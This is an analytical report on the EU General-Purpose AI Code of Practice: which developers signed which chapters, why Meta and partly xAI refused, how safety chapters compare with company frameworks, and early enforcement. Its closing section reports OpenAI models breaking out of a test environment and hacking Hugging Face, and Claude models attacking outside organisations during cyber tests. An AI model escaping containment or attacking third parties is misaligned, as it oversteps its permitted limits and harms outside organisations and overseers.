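The list doesn't always show which chapters a company accepted, either. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that Aleph Alpha would endorse the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk. The Commission lists the company without qualification, although it adds a note about xAI. This is probably because the Safety and Security chapter is optional for a developer that has no model with systemic risk and doesn't plan to build one. For such a company, signing "in full" may mean accepting only two chapters.

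### Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit. It had already agreed to sign when OpenAI announced that it would sign too on 11 July 2025, the day after the code was published, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Mistral had also joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. A company can want the law postponed and still choose the simplest way to comply once it knows the law will apply on time, so Mistral's quick signature is weak evidence that it liked the rules.

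OpenAI decided to sign almost as quickly. Stieffatre reported that a spokesman had said, after the code was published, that the company was still examining the text. During the drafting, OpenAI and five other large American companies had asked for a code "as simple as possible".

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional only on the AI Board formally approving "the current version". This protected OpenAI from committing to a text that member states might still change. The European Writers' Council later urged them to change it, but the text stayed the same.

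OpenAI's main argument for signing was that it already did much of what the code required. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing and releasing powerful models first published in 2023, and to the "system cards" describing the tests and limitations of its major models. It also mentioned its network of outside testers and its public website of safety test results. In OpenAI's view, this work had helped inform "a workable Code of Practice".

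OpenAI used most of the announcement to launch a European campaign for data centres, AI in schools, government partnerships and national start-up funds. It complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe and asked for simpler compliance for small companies. OpenAI evidently wanted governments as customers and partners, and refusing to sign would have been an awkward start. That gave it a commercial reason to sign early, though it doesn't mean its safety argument was insincere.

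A year later, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI called itself the first American signatory and wrote that workable rules give companies "the certainty to keep building".

Anthropic was next, and MLex reported its announcement on 22 July in *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Anthropic was not one of the six companies that had asked for a simpler text, and it was the most positive of the large American developers about the code's requirements.

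Anthropic wrote that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that it had long supported these principles. It had already called for rules requiring developers to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks. It also said the frameworks required by the Safety and Security chapter built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

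Anthropic's one reservation was about flexibility. It argued that developers were still working out how to assess the risks the code covers, and that different risks need different methods. Anthropic had revised its own policy several times in less than two years as it learned from using it. For example, a recent update had clarified which kinds of attackers its security measures were meant to stop.

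The code already allows for much of this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it generally lets developers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the state of the art, as long as they justify the choice. They also see a drawback, because companies may interpret the code differently and make it harder to enforce. Anthropic was therefore asking the AI Office to preserve discretion that the chairs had already given developers.

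### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July that the company would probably sign, according to Reuters' *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns*. Microsoft gave little explanation for its decision, and it was on the first list of signatories.

During the drafting, Microsoft and Google shared objections on scope and copyright. Microsoft doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the final text resolved them. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, welcomed improvements in the protection of trade secrets and a closer fit with the AI Act. But it speaks for many companies, so its approval is only a rough guide to Microsoft's reasons for signing.

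Google's path to signing is the best documented. After its private complaint to the Commission in January 2025, it criticised the code publicly in February and cast doubt on whether it would sign. Whitwam (2025) writes in *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that Google initially opposed the code as too harsh. The day after the code was published, Google still had not decided whether to sign.

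Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the code. The Commission had asked existing developers to sign by 1 August. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company was joining several others, "including U.S. model providers". OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to signing. Euronews reported that Meta was the only large American technology company to have ruled out signing at that point.

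Walker's positive reasons for signing were fairly thin. He hoped that the code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to secure AI tools, and he said that widespread use of AI could add €1.4 trillion a year, or 8%, to the European economy by 2034. He also thanked the Commission for the chance to comment and said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early text.

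Then he listed three things that could still discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

Google had raised its copyright objection throughout the drafting. The chairs had dropped the dataset checks but tightened other measures after March, so Google still had reason to dislike the final chapter. Walker did not say which measures he thought departed from the law.

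The complaint about slow approvals is harder to interpret, because neither the AI Act nor the code requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release. Walker may have meant the work a company has to finish before release, including testing by outsiders. That work could delay a release, although the exceptions to outside testing limit the problem.

Google was partly right about trade secrets, because the documentation form covers details that companies would not normally publish. However, much of this information stays confidential, and refusing to sign would not have kept it from the regulator. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, so a developer worried about its secrets could reasonably conclude that signing was safer.

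Google signed the code without any opt-outs, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), although it could have left out copyright, the chapter it disliked most. Opting out would have required Google to prove its copyright compliance in some other way, for one of the largest collections of models and products in the industry. xAI signed a day later but left out copyright, Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

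Walker's objections came too late to change the text, which the chairs had finished on 10 July. They make more sense as an opening position on how strictly the AI Office would interpret the code and how it would revise it. Google kept some bargaining power over both because it could still withdraw. Walker promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate" and to remain "an active voice" for policies that favour innovation.

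Amazon's decision to sign became public with the first list of signatories on 1 August. Amazon and IBM were also among the six companies that had asked for a simpler code, of which only Meta refused to sign. Unlike Google, neither Amazon nor IBM seems to have published its reasons for signing or any reservations.

The same day, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not make that accusation in their statements. The Commission did pressure companies by promising closer scrutiny of those that didn't sign, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline.

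### What smaller developers get from signing

Most companies on the list are much smaller than Google. They include Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and Pleias, a French developer that trains open models on texts that are out of copyright or openly licensed. Almawave, Domyn and the telecoms company Fastweb are Italian.

Aleph Alpha has explained its decision most fully. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the company writes that the AI Office invited it to contribute to the drafting and that it "helped shape" the code. By then, Aleph Alpha had moved away from building the most advanced models and towards AI products for businesses, including versions of other companies' models that it trains further.

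Aleph Alpha valued the code's emphasis on transparency towards customers and public authorities, which it considers important for trust. It also approved of obligations that take a developer's size into account and of enforcement through dialogue, two features that matter most to a company without a large legal department.

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells a language model that hospitals use to summarise medical notes. The model is far below the systemic-risk threshold, so only the duties in Article 53 apply. If the company signs, it fills in the documentation form, adopts the copyright measures and publishes its summary of training content. If the AI Office asks how the company complies, the company can send the completed form. If a software firm that builds on the model asks for more information, the company has 14 days to answer.

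A company that doesn't sign has to design its own documentation, and if it justifies that documentation with the gap analysis the Commission suggests, it has to study the code anyway. Google can give this work to a team of lawyers, but at a company of 40 people it could take up much of one employee's time.

Open-source developers below the threshold gain less. They are already exempt from the documentation duties, so the code helps them mainly with their copyright policy. A developer like Pleias, which avoids most copyrighted material, should find the copyright chapter relatively easy to follow.

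If a small developer signs the Safety and Security chapter as well, the Commission expects it to specify which models it will apply the chapter to. Signing may appeal to a company that wants to reassure cautious customers or expects to cross the threshold later. For most small developers, it would mean a lot of extra work to manage risks that the law doesn't require them to assess.

Signing also has a reputational benefit. An obscure company could appear on an official EU page alongside OpenAI and Microsoft by completing a form and sending an email. That may have attracted some of the firms that later disappeared from the list.

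Many signatories also signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content in 2026. The European Commission lists Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Meta, which did not sign the general-purpose code, signed the labelling code too, so a company's signature on the labelling code is a poor guide to its view of the general-purpose one.

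### What the safety chapter added to existing company rules

No signatory appears to have published an estimate of what signing cost it. That cost is the difference between what a developer spends following the code and what it would spend complying with the AI Act in some other way. For developers of the most advanced models, it depends largely on how far the Safety and Security chapter went beyond what they were already doing.

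OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had safety frameworks by mid-2025. Google's was the Frontier Safety Framework, written by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Although their terms differed, each company defined levels of dangerous capability, tested its models for them, and promised stronger safeguards when a model reached one. The code uses the same basic method, so all three companies had existing work to build on.

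| Subject | The three companies' practice in mid-2025 | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Capability levels for chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research; for cyberattacks at OpenAI and Google only | Assessment of four fixed risks, including harmful manipulation, and a search for others |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | The company's own thresholds and safeguards | The company's own criteria, with a safety margin for uncertainty |
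| Outside testing | Used when the company chose | Required before release unless an exception applies |
| Reporting on a new model | Public reports, with content chosen by the company | A confidential report to the AI Office justifying the release |
| Serious incidents | No common deadlines for telling a regulator | Deadlines of two to 15 days |
| Responsibility inside the company | Each company's own committees and officers | Four defined responsibilities, with adequate resources |

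Harmful manipulation was the clearest addition to the list of risks. It covers the use of models to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for instance by deceiving voters. None of the three frameworks had a capability level for it in July 2025. OpenAI had included persuasion in its original framework but removed it in April 2025, preferring to deal with it through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. By signing the Code three months later, OpenAI agreed to assess that risk.

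Google added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, less than two months after announcing that it would sign. The timing suggests the code had some influence, but Google may have planned the change anyway.

The required risk assessment also covers more than capability tests. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, developers must work through scenarios that could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring the model after release. They must also test what a model can do when it has access to tools or is part of a larger system. The leading companies already did some of this, but they had not committed to the whole process for every model that the chapter covers.

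The code made outside testing the default for signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already worked with outside testers, but they did so by choice and could have skipped it for a later model, for example because a competitor was about to release a similar one. A signatory can skip outside testing only under one of the code's exceptions.

Cybersecurity may have been one of the more expensive parts of the code. The European Commission used the security measures as its example of why signatories might need time to implement the code. These measures protect a model's weights from theft. A company can't meet them just by rewriting a policy, and may need to change how its staff access the weights and how it monitors its computers. Anthropic had introduced stricter security for its most capable model in May 2025, so it probably had less left to do than a developer that had not.

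The rules on internal responsibility have needed explanation. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) divides this responsibility into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Signatories must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

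OpenAI had already given this kind of job to a safety advisory group and Anthropic to a responsible scaling officer, but neither company had promised a regulator that these people would have the resources to do it. The report mainly discusses how companies should divide the four responsibilities, which it identifies as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

Perhaps the largest change was that the AI Office could hold the companies to their promises. Before, a company could rewrite its framework whenever it liked, and outsiders could do little except criticise it. Under the code, a signatory has to give its framework to the AI Office, explain later changes, and justify each release in a report that the AI Office can compare with the company's commitments.

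OpenAI's later documents suggest that its Preparedness Framework was not enough on its own. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which builds on the first and explains how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements such as the code. It covers subjects including model reports, security and incident response. Some of this is probably existing practice reorganized for a regulator, so the new document doesn't prove that OpenAI had to change its model testing much.

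Complying with the chapter probably took the least extra work, relative to their size, for companies that already had such frameworks. The chapter may also have helped them, since a competitor that had spent less on safety would have to catch up to sign. That gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to support the chapter whether or not they approved of how the chairs had written it. Google had the same advantage on safety, but its public objections suggest it expected the copyright and disclosure requirements to be a greater burden.

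## xAI signed one chapter, Meta none

Google signed the Copyright chapter despite its objections. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and refused the Transparency and Copyright chapters. Meta refused all three chapters.

### How xAI's partial signature works

A developer that doesn't sign a chapter still has all the legal duties it covers. According to the European Commission's list of signatories, xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means".

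The AI Office can therefore check xAI's handling of systemic risk against the chapter's commitments, but it has to assess whatever documentation and copyright measures xAI designs on its own.

This also affects outsiders, such as a picture agency that believes xAI's crawler ignored its opt-out. If xAI had signed the Copyright chapter, the agency could complain to a named contact, and xAI would have to act within a reasonable time. Since it didn't sign, xAI doesn't need a contact. The AI Act still requires it to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, but the agency would have to persuade the AI Office or a court that the policy was inadequate, which is harder than showing that xAI broke a commitment.

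xAI announced its decision in a short post on X, quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It wrote that it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the AI Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an overreach. It gave no examples, and did not respond when asked whether it would sign the other two chapters later. In September 2026, the Commission's list still showed only one.

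Some of xAI's complaint is about the AI Act itself, whose requirements apply whether or not xAI signs the other two chapters. At most, not signing them spares xAI the details that the code adds, such as the standard documentation form and the 14-day limit for answering companies that build on its models.

xAI's choice was unusual because it accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and refused the two lighter ones. Aleph Alpha had planned to do the opposite. A developer might avoid the copyright commitments because they restrict the data it can collect. The benefit of refusing the Transparency chapter is less clear, since xAI has to prepare most of that documentation anyway.

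There is no public evidence on whether xAI took part in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory named eleven of the just over thirty companies invited to the provider workshops, and xAI was not one of them. It could have been among the others, or it could have joined the plenary without attending the workshops.

### Meta's path to refusal

Meta's involvement is much better documented. The AI Office invited it to the provider workshops. In a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft a case of "regulatory overreach" and "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU", according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

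On 4 February 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels. He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*.

Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so Meta may still have been undecided and bargaining.

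By May, Meta was telling governments that fixing the draft code alone could not resolve its problems. In *Why Europe needs to "Stop the Clock" and rethink the AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), Meta wrote that these problems were "emblematic of the issues with the AI Act itself." It wanted the Commission to suspend the Act for at least two years.

Meta's basic objection was that the EU had set out to regulate risky uses of AI and had ended up regulating the underlying models as well. The chairs couldn't fix this because they had no power to change the law. Meta sent the paper to people who might get the law changed: Germany's digital ministry on 19 May, members of the Bundestag on 23 May and the economics ministry on 13 June, according to Facebook Germany's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften*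 (2025), the register entry of Meta's German subsidiary.

Kaplan announced Meta's refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also cited a letter in which large European companies had asked for a pause, and warned that overreach would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe (PYMNTS, *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'*).

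By then, the Commission had clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out. If Meta had objected only to the copyright measures, it could have signed the other two chapters, so it evidently did not want to sign any of them.

### Testing Kaplan's two reasons

Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so his reasons can only be tested against the provisions that fit them best.

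He was right that the code leaves some uncertainty. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, companies must judge for themselves which safety measures are "appropriate", and the Copyright chapter does not settle what counts as lawful access to a work. Meta could reasonably have concluded that signing would not guarantee protection from fines.

But most of this uncertainty comes from the AI Act, and Meta can't escape it by refusing to sign. It still has to decide how to document its models and what its copyright policy should contain, without relying on a text that the Commission has assessed as adequate. If it gets these wrong, it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover. Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). At that rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

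Signing could also create new legal risks. A signatory makes specific promises that are not in the AI Act, and someone suing the company might try to use them against it. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper on the second draft, a group of developers also worried that signing might look like agreeing that EU copyright law applied outside the EU. Meta raised a similar concern about the AI Act in October 2025. The idea was already in the AI Act's preamble, under which developers selling in the EU need a copyright policy wherever they trained their models.

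Kaplan's second reason is also partly correct. The code makes testing by outsiders the default, but Article 55 does not require it. The code also calls for a contact for copyright complaints, which the AI Act does not require.

Many of the other additions, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, are details that Article 56 requires, so it is an exaggeration to say the code goes "far beyond" the AI Act. Meta could also have avoided the additions by proposing its own way to meet the law's requirements, as it now must.

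The Commission responded mostly with a reminder that companies that refused to sign might face more scrutiny (ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*). This did not answer the complaint about scope.

On the day Meta refused to sign, the Commission also published its guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, so Meta had little time to consider whether they made the law clearer. The guidelines did not satisfy Meta, which in September 2025 asked Germany's economics ministry to support revising them, along with the code and the templates, according to Facebook Germany's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). Meta may have wanted to change a code it had refused to sign because it expected the AI Office to use it as a benchmark for everyone.

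### What the chairs had already conceded

Only a few phrases from Meta's confidential paper on the second draft are public, so Meta's detailed demands are unknown. The developers' joint paper on the same draft is the best available substitute, but it does not name the companies behind it, and Meta may not have been one of them.

| Request in the joint paper | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
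|---|---|---|
| Take large-scale discrimination off the main list of risks | Moved to an optional list | Still off the main list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Remove the checks on third-party datasets | Greatly reduced | Removed |
| Remove the duty to ensure lawful access, or only encourage it | Replaced by a ban on bypassing paywalls and similar barriers | Much the same |
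| Remove the measure on opt-outs other than robots.txt, or at least require only "reasonable efforts" | Little change | Stricter: a firm duty for signals that meet certain conditions |
| Reconsider the contact for copyright complaints | Kept, for complaints about breaches of the code | Kept, with a duty to act on complaints |
| Make outside assessment optional | Required for every identified risk, with exceptions | Outside testing of models required, with exceptions |

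Developers got most of what they wanted on the first three points and lost on the other three, most clearly on outside assessment. The joint paper proposed that the chairs merely encourage it, and only when a developer lacked the necessary expertise and also couldn't show that its model added no substantial risk. The chairs made it the default, but they dropped "non-restrictive access" for outside evaluators, which the paper had called a "red line".

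The joint paper contains the same phrase about reversing the burden of proof in copyright law that Google and Microsoft used in their lobbying papers, so the companies probably drew on a shared text. It also refers to an open question in the chairs' feedback form about taking discrimination off the main list. The chairs were apparently considering this change before they received the request, so lobbying alone is less likely to explain it.

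By July 2025, the code was closer on several points to what developers wanted than the draft Meta had attacked. Google and Microsoft had also objected to that draft, but they signed the code. Meta still complained of overreach, and further concessions from the chairs might not have changed its mind, since its main demand was to suspend the law.

### Other explanations for the refusal

Meta's own documents best support the explanation that it didn't want the EU to regulate general-purpose models at all. In October 2025, when the Commission was collecting views on how to simplify its digital laws, Meta asked it to remove the rules for these models from the AI Act. In its submission, which is also in the German register, Meta argued that lawmakers added the rules after the Commission had completed its impact assessment and without estimating their cost.

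This is the closest Meta came in these papers to complaining about an unfair procedure. Its complaint was about how the EU made the law, so better-run workshops on the code could not have resolved it.

Meta also criticised the use of training compute to identify systemic risk. It argued that developers can't measure compute precisely and noted that the AI Office's guidelines accept a 30% margin of error. It added that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the training cost.

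The point about DeepSeek is a fair criticism of using compute to measure risk. The margin of error matters less, because it affects only models near the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Even an estimate 30% lower, about 2.7 × 10^25, would be well above the threshold of 10^25.

A company trying to get the rules abolished would have found it awkward to sign a code based on them. All the explanations are inferences, but this one best fits the sequence of events.

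Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for others to download and change. A developer can't recall such a model or see everything people do with it, which makes it harder to monitor risks after release. The joint paper raised this problem, and Kaplan complained in February about hurdles for open-source models. The AI Act's open-source exemption would not have covered Meta's largest models.

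This may well have contributed to the refusal. But the monitoring problem exists whether or not a company signs, and Mistral, which also releases open models, signed quickly. The final chapter also sensibly requires a signatory to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes them.

Authors were suing Meta over its training data. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Meta had used LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, to train Llama 3. Meta might have feared that promising to avoid pirate sites would draw attention to its use of LibGen. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also faced copyright lawsuits and signed. Meta could have left out the Copyright chapter, as xAI did, so the lawsuits can't explain why it refused the other two chapters.

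Meta's wider disputes with the EU may have made it less interested in the Commission's goodwill. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Meta's October submission also asked for changes to EU privacy and cybersecurity law, so its campaign against the AI Act was part of a broader one. But Google had its own long-running disputes with the Commission and still signed. The Commission's preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook are addictive by design played no part in Meta's decision, because it came a year later, in July 2026.

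Meta may have expected the EU to postpone the rules, which would have left little benefit in signing. If so, it was wrong, since the July 2026 amendment left these rules in force.

Meta does not seem to have changed its mind about the code. It sent two more papers to Germany's digital ministry in February and March 2026, as part of its campaign to pause implementation of the AI Act, and it was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September.

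### The code that Meta did sign

On 28 July 2026, Meta announced that it was signing another EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. This code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated content recognisable. The final text was available in June. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber reported in its newsletter of 20 July that the Commission had found the code adequate (WKO, 2026). PPC Land dates the finalised code's publication to the same day.

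The drafting followed the same basic method as for the general-purpose code. Independent experts wrote the text with input from interested groups, and the AI Office organised the process. Among other changes, the final version removed an option in earlier drafts that let companies use a provenance certificate instead of a watermark for text.

The first part of the labelling code is for companies that provide systems for generating content. According to PPC Land, it requires them to:

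- mark images, audio and video in at least two ways, with digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive;
- watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model processes), even though short passages are harder to mark reliably;
- offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system, and delete anything submitted to it immediately after the check;
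- make their detection methods work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027.

Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for the detection tool in some circumstances. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the AI Act's marking and detection rules.

The second part is for organisations that use these systems, such as publishers and advertisers. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. People must be able to see the label when they first encounter the content. A video needs one at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. The Commission has published free icons for fully generated and partly modified material.

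More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by 31 July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The general-purpose code has 21 listed signatories, but it is open to a much smaller group, since far fewer organisations develop general-purpose models than publish AI-generated content.

Meta's European policy chief, Markus Reinisch, warned against a growing number of labels "overwhelming people" and making regulation more complex for companies. Google had expressed similar concerns when it signed four days earlier.

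Both codes are voluntary texts by independent experts, and both help companies comply with duties that bind them anyway. The maximum fines are the same. Since Meta accepted one code and rejected the other, it seems to object to what the general-purpose code contains and, above all, to the law behind it, but probably not to this way of making rules.

The labelling code is also closer to the regulation Meta said it wanted, because it deals with what AI systems produce and how people use that output. Meta could support it while still arguing that the EU should not regulate the models themselves.

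Meta may also have had practical reasons to accept the labelling code. It had been labelling AI-generated content since 2024 and was already working with other companies on technical standards, so the code probably required fewer changes. Refusing it would also have been more trouble than refusing the general-purpose code, because a company that complies with Article 50 in its own way may have to convince authorities in different member states, whereas Meta can discuss its compliance with the general-purpose rules with the AI Office alone.

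Timing may have mattered too. Meta was still campaigning for a two-year pause when it refused the general-purpose code, but by the time it signed the labelling code, the duties were five days from taking effect and a delay was unlikely. So the comparison is reasonable evidence that Meta objected to the content rather than the method, but it does not show which part of the content mattered most.

### Federal review in the United States

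Meta was also slow to accept outside scrutiny in the United States. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for voluntary government review (*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026). Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026).

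The reviews look for abilities and weaknesses that could matter for national security, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on pre-release testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to such testing in May, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

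xAI's decisions in Europe and the United States are consistent. It accepted safety testing in both places, while rejecting the EU's copyright and transparency commitments. Meta's are harder to interpret. Its absence from both arrangements makes hostility to Brussels a less complete explanation for its refusal of the code, and suggests that it may be more reluctant than its competitors to let outsiders examine its most capable models.

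Meta had rejected the code outright, but it did not do the same with the American reviews. In *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, Hale (2026) quotes the title words from a message apparently sent by Meta. No later public report seems to confirm whether Meta signed.

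## What signing has meant since enforcement began

A company that signs the code promises to keep the commitments in it, but much of the evidence of whether it does goes to the AI Office in confidence. Outsiders have to rely on a few public documents, short summaries of meetings, and what officials and journalists say about enforcement. The AI Office's most pointed questions so far have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were among the first to sign.

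### The year before enforcement

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls supervision between August 2025 and August 2026 "very cooperative". His firm represents developers of general-purpose models, so he saw it first-hand, but only from the companies' side.

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but by August 2026 many had published only sketchy information or nothing at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some were not yet required to, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Euractiv does not separate signatories from other companies, so its report can't show whether signatories did better.

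Signatories also differed on giving the Commission access to their models. IAPP reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the AI Office had the power to demand this, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, though other EU officials took a milder tone.

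Both companies had signed the Safety and Security chapter, so their signatures did not settle how much they would show the regulator voluntarily.

Some signatories have published documents about their compliance. OpenAI's account of its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, describes the procedures the company says it follows, but readers can't tell from it whether staff follow them when a release is late.

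### The Signatory Taskforce

Developers that sign can also join the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code. The AI Office announced the taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most signatories have joined.

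Members discuss what the commitments mean in practice and share research findings. They can comment on the AI Office's guidance documents, but this does not replace public consultation. The group may also gather views from outsiders. It must meet at least once a year and had met four times by 17 July 2026.

The rules of procedure and the list of members are in a public handbook, the Vademecum. The AI Office promised to register the meetings and publish "high-level summaries" that leave out commercially confidential information.

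As in the provider workshops held during the drafting, the companies discuss the rules with the regulator and everyone else gets a summary. The summaries are an improvement on the missing minutes, but they may not reveal much about who influenced what. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers what the AI Office presented at the July meeting but does not attribute a position to any company.

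One subject of that meeting was "marginal-risk" clauses in developers' safety frameworks. These cover cases where a company considers going further with its own models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. For example, a developer may have promised not to release a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks. If a rival then releases one that does, the developer could use the clause to argue that its own model adds little danger, because attackers can already use the rival's.

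The AI Office told members to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If it interprets "exceptional" loosely, companies could each cite the others' releases and all gradually lower their standards.

The AI Office also explained how developers can assess a released model's risks using information about what people do with it. It went through the copyright measure on publishing information about crawlers.

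Members therefore heard what the AI Office expected two weeks before it could enforce the rules. Meta and other companies that had not signed could read about the meeting but not take part.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

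The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives threats to fundamental rights as an example of systemic risk, alongside the four risks that every signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must assess. A signatory that considered only those four would be taking a chance, even though the chairs had moved discrimination off the main list.

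On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not publish the companies' names or the full questions, but EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen described the main subjects to Euractiv.

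| Subject | What the AI Office wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Security | How developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI |
| Outside evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside |
| Use after release | How developers monitor what people do with a model |
| Copyright | How developers comply with EU copyright rules |

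The Safety and Security chapter covers the first three subjects. A signatory that had kept its commitments should already have had most of the answers in its framework and model reports. These questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, while the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published their training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

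Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way of "complying with its three chapters". If he is right, the AI Office uses the code as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, as Meta had apparently expected.

The document was titled "Simple request for information", which is a mild form of enforcement. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

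Virkkunen said the Commission was prepared to take every step necessary to make companies comply, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September. Ten days later, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

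### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

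EU officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. This suggests that the companies took incident reporting seriously. However, the officials did not say when each company discovered or reported its incident, so it is unclear whether they met the code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

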